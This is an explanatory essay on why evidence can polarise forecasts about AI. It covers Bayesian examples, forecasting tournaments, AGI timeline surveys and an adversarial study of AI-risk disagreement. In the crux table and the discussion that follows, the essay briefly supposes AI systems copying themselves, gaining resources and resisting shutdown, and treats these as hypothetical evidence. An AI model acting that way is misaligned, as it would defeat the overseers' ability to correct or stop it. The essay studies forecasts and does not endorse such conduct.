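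The same evidence can push two people's beliefs further apart even if they agree on how the relevant factors are related. Jern and colleagues imagine two doctors who know that high cholesterol points to one disease in patients with low blood sugar and to another in patients with high blood sugar. The doctors see the same cholesterol result but have different hunches about the patient's blood sugar, so each becomes surer of a different diagnosis. If the result depended only on the disease, and the doctors agreed on how probable it was under each disease, their beliefs would have to move in the same direction.

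### How a win can move two people apart

For an AI result, how the system won might play the role of blood sugar. Let $H$ be the hypothesis that human-level AI will arrive within 20 years, and $C$ the hypothesis that wins at single tasks come from general methods rather than work on each task. In this invented example, an optimist and a sceptic both start at 50% for $H$, treat $H$ and $C$ as independent, and agree on how probable the next win is for each combination of $H$ and $C$.

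| | Human-level AI within 20 years | Not within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Wins come from general methods | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Wins come from task-specific work | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The optimist gives $C$ a probability of 90%, so the chance of a win is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.76 if human-level AI is coming and 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.42 if it isn't. The ratio is about 1.8, so a win raises the optimist's forecast from 50% to about 64%. The sceptic gives $C$ a probability of 10%. The same table then gives 0.44 and 0.58, so a win lowers the sceptic's forecast from 50% to about 43%. A win raises a person's forecast if they give $C$ a probability of more than a third, and lowers it if they give less.

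Psychologists call it belief polarisation when the same evidence strengthens two people's opposing views. If the optimist had started at 60% and the sceptic at 40%, the win would have moved them to about 73% and 34%.

The sceptic's forecast drops only because the 0.6 in the bottom row is larger than the 0.4 beside it. Both people have to believe that, if wins come from task-specific work, they are more common when human-level AI is far away. This belief is rather strained, though it could be true. Companies that see no route to general ability might spend their money on specialist systems and win many contests, while companies that do see one might put their best people on it and neglect the contests. The belief also has the awkward consequence that, if a win lowers the sceptic's forecast to 43%, a failure has to raise it, in this case to 57%.

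Sceptics more often hold the simpler view that engineers could have built Deep Blue whether or not human-level AI was near, which implies a ratio of about 1. If both numbers in the bottom row are 0.5, the sceptic goes from 50% to 52% and the optimist from 50% to 65%. They end up further apart even though both have moved up.

With the numbers in the original table, another win would do little to settle their disagreement about $C$, because wins are nearly as common without general methods as with them. But if somebody showed them how the system had won, they would agree about $C$ and therefore about $H$. Each would put $H$ at 67% if the system had used general methods, and at 40% if it hadn't.

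### How much of this is reasonable?

In a 1979 experiment, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two invented studies, one suggesting that it deters crime and one suggesting that it doesn't. Both sides became more convinced of what they already believed. Psychologists have usually called this biased, but Jern and colleagues offer a more charitable explanation. If a reader thinks that researchers tend to find what they expect, and that most researchers disagree with her, a study against her view won't surprise her. A study that supports her view is strong evidence, because somebody apparently found it despite expecting the opposite.

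*Bayesian Belief Polarization* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2009) describes simulations suggesting that polarisation is fairly common among reasoners who follow the rules of probability. In a later experiment by the same researchers, people's beliefs tended to move in the directions this kind of analysis predicts. Two people who draw opposite conclusions from a benchmark may therefore both be reasoning well, though these findings don't show that they are.

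One way to catch bad reasoning is to look for changes of mind that people could have predicted. *Rational Polarization*, by the philosopher Kevin Dorst, points out that on the standard theory, a person's current opinion must equal the average of the opinions they expect to hold later. The sceptic in the example passes this test. They give a win a 51% chance, and a 51% chance of ending up at 43% plus a 49% chance of ending up at 57% averages to about 50%, which is their current opinion.

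A sceptic who becomes more doubtful after a win ("mere calculation") and also after a failure ("it can't even count") does not pass. Neither does an optimist who treats every win as progress and every failure as a bug that says nothing about the future. If a win would raise someone's forecast, a failure has to lower it, if only slightly. (Dorst himself thinks that predictable polarisation can be rational, but he has to give up some of the standard assumptions to defend it.)

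In *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, Dorst also argues that people's beliefs change in predictable ways when they sort themselves into like-minded groups, and that this is a problem for the standard theory. Someone choosing between a job at an AI company and one in a university department full of critics could probably guess which way each would push their forecast. On the standard theory, a predictable shift like this isn't a response to evidence.

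### What did forecasters expect of the benchmarks?

In 2022, 169 people made predictions about AI and other risks in a forecasting tournament. Some were specialists, and others were "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of predicting events in many fields. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to the AI results that later occurred.

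| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. But the four misses shouldn't count as four separate pieces of evidence, because language models improving faster than expected would make all four forecasts wrong. The forecasters also weren't pessimistic about technology in general. They expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines to be removing far more carbon dioxide from the air than they were.

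The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' short-term accuracy, measured on the tournament's 38 questions with known answers, and how dangerous they thought AI or other threats would be by 2100. Individual forecasters also did no better than a simple rule that extended the existing trend. The tournament is therefore good evidence that forecasters were too cautious about benchmarks, but weak evidence about whose long-term view is right.

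### Why did the experts still say 2050?

The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers collected between 20 April and 11 May 2026. In one question, respondents forecast METR's time horizon, the length of software task that an AI system can complete at a given success rate. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. At an 80% success rate, the longest horizon at the start of the survey was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3.

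On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. More than four fifths of the increase that experts expected by December had already happened. The institute has said separately that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

Yet the median expert in the same survey put AGI at 2050. The survey defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. An expert could be far too cautious about software tasks and still be right that such a system is decades away, because it must meet this standard in every such occupation,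 including those where AI improves most slowly.

The 2050 figure is also conditional. It is the median date if AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Someone who held both median views would give AGI only about a 40% chance of arriving by 2050. The conditional forecast gave a 25% chance of arrival by 2039 and 75% by 2065, so that person's overall chance would probably reach 50% in the late 2050s. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of arrival before 2100, with a conditional median date of 2047.

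Strictly speaking, panellists were forecasting whether, and when, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI existed. A panellist who expects colleagues to be slow to admit it should give a later date than for AGI itself. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after readers objected to how it had presented another question about the panel's later verdict, according to comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the survey. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* survey, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that respondents had to choose among scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. They could not reject all three, even if they expected less progress than in the slow scenario.

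Forecasters changed their minds a little. The institute asked the same people twice, nine months apart, to rate on a ten-point scale how important AI would be by 2040. Electricity is an 8 on this scale, and agriculture is a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between the two groups narrowed. But 74% of respondents stayed within a point of their earlier answer.

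Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that differences between experts accounted for only about half of the variation in the survey's forecasts. The other half came from the wide range of outcomes that each expert thought possible.

AI Futures, a forecasting group, used METR's measurements more directly. Its original model used the time horizon to estimate when an "Automated Coder" would arrive, meaning an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. A longer horizon could therefore bring the date forward without anyone having to make a new judgement about what it meant. In April 2026 the group moved its dates earlier, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, moved them slightly earlier again. METR's software tasks are better evidence about an Automated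 Coder, which needs to master only one kind of work, than about AGI in the institute's sense, which needs to master every kind.

### The crowd's date and its four tests

The best-known crowd forecast moved later while models improved on one benchmark after another. In August 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, was that the first "weakly general AI" would arrive in April 2027. By July 2026, the median had moved to August 2028, so the expected wait had grown from about 20 months to about 25.

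| Forecast in 2026 | What has to exist | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system that can pass four tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | One system that can pass harder tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 |
| Institute's superforecasters | A system better than top professionals at nearly all non-physical work | 2047, if before 2100 |
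| Institute's experts | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |

A person could give all four dates without contradicting themselves, since easier milestones should come first. The 22-year gap between the top and bottom rows therefore overstates how much the two groups disagree.

For the earliest date, Metaculus requires a single system that can:

- pass a typed Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person, at the standard of the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a former contest for chatbots
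- get at least 90% on Winograd schemas, questions such as what "it" refers to in "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big"
- do as well as a student at the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, working from images of the pages
- learn the 1984 video game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play

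Metaculus was founded on the sensible idea of replacing endless arguments about whether a system is general with questions people can check, such as whether it has passed an exam. But users are therefore forecasting how systems will do on these tests and how the results will be judged, while newspapers report the answer as a date for AGI. Anyone who reads the forecast that way is inferring general ability from a handful of narrow successes.

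The rules are meant to prevent this by requiring a unified system, one that can, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report its progress in Montezuma's Revenge. *None of these indicators actually imply that the "AGI" meeting them would*, a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this isn't enough. Somebody could train a single language model further on SAT questions, Winograd schemas and the game. It would count as unified because it would be one network with no separate part for the game, but the extra training might well make it worse at everything else. The objection seems right, because the rules don't forbid special preparation. A model that passed all four tests without it would probably be good at much else, since scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together.

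The tests also differ greatly in difficulty. A model at gold-medal standard in the Mathematical Olympiad should find SAT mathematics easy. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023), a LessWrong post, calls the Turing test the hardest because it is the only one with an opponent. The questions on an exam are fixed, but a judge who finds a weakness can exploit it, as the attackers who beat KataGo did.

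The question could also stay open after general AI had arrived, because a system could be doing most office work before anybody put it through all four tests. The Loebner Prize last took place in 2019, and companies have little commercial reason to test their systems on a forty-year-old video game. Some users may have moved their dates later because they expected such a delay, and others because they had become more sceptical about AI. We can't tell from the median alone how many had each reason, so the 16-month slip is poor evidence for the sceptics, just as a move 16 months earlier would have been for the optimists.

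One way to avoid this problem is to give forecasters a hypothetical result and ask only what would follow from it. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey that asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters to predict how fast AI would progress, and how society would change, under several such results. METR ran it because people disagreed so much about what its measurements of AI research ability implied.

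### Eight weeks of argument

Perhaps people disagree because they haven't heard each other's arguments properly. The institute tested this in April and May 2023 by bringing together 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), which reports the study, defines such a catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years.

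The 11 "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two specialists. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded the study, had recommended many of them. The sceptics doubted that AI would destroy humanity, but they still expected it to progress. They gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, slightly higher than the concerned group's 88%.

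Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The two groups debated on an online forum. They also held video calls that paired one member of each group, and each had to summarise the other's view.

| | Median risk at the start | Median risk at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

Even this small movement wasn't all due to the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had taken AI more seriously than they expected after GPT-4's release. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle to agreement, since each side could list the other's best arguments fairly accurately. The study was small, and Rosenberg and colleagues chose participants because they firmly disagreed, so it can't show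 how ordinary undecided readers would respond.

Participants also searched for "cruxes", events that should change someone's mind if they happen, or don't happen, by 2030. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas and made forecasts on the most promising. The table gives the median forecasts for some of them. Each figure is a separate median, so the figures in a row may not be exactly consistent with each other.

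| Event by 2030 | Concerned: risk if it happens | Concerned: risk if not | Sceptics: risk if it happens | Sceptics: risk if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves novel mathematics problems | 20% | 23.75% | 0.12% | 0.10% |
| AI alone writes five journal review articles and five hit apps | 21% | 21% | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 22.78% | 1.00% | 0.10% |
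| Leading alignment researchers halve their own risk estimates | 6% | 32.39% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Superforecasters raise their estimate of extinction risk to 5% or more | 28% | 16.67% | 1.00% | 0.02% |

New mathematics and hit apps would barely have changed the median forecasts. Both groups already expected AI to become very capable, so they treated such results as almost no evidence either way on this question (a likelihood ratio near 1). Evidence that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown would have raised the sceptics' forecast tenfold, but they saw only a 1% chance of such evidence appearing. On average, learning whether it did would have narrowed the gap between a typical pair by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

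For each group, the most informative event due by 2030 was a change of mind among people it already trusted. That could be sensible, because a careful colleague who changes her mind has probably learned something. It also means the two groups would learn from different people. For example, the median sceptic's forecast wouldn't move if the alignment researchers halved their estimates.

Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that people's expectations may also affect how they imagine an event. If told that an AI had resisted being shut down, someone who expects dangerous AI might picture it holding out against a powerful government, while someone who doesn't might picture a trivial incident that only technically met the definition. Like Alice and Bob at the chessboard, they would be filling in a missing fact in different ways.

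Most of the remaining gap between the groups came from four disagreements: how soon AI would far surpass people in every field, how often AI systems would develop goals that threatened humanity, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. The groups were much closer on a broader question, the chance that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years. The concerned group put it at 40% and the sceptics at 30%.

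The groups also trusted different kinds of argument. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they doubted long chains of theory. The concerned group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived, and gave more weight to theory. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* suggested that this difference might arise because people who predict a break with the past have no precedent to point to and must rely on theory, rather than because of temperament. Another reader accepted this but replied that long arguments about the future usually turn out to be wrong, whatever the reason for making them.

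Most of the study's questions will have answers in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how much people should then trust the more accurate group's forecasts for 2100.
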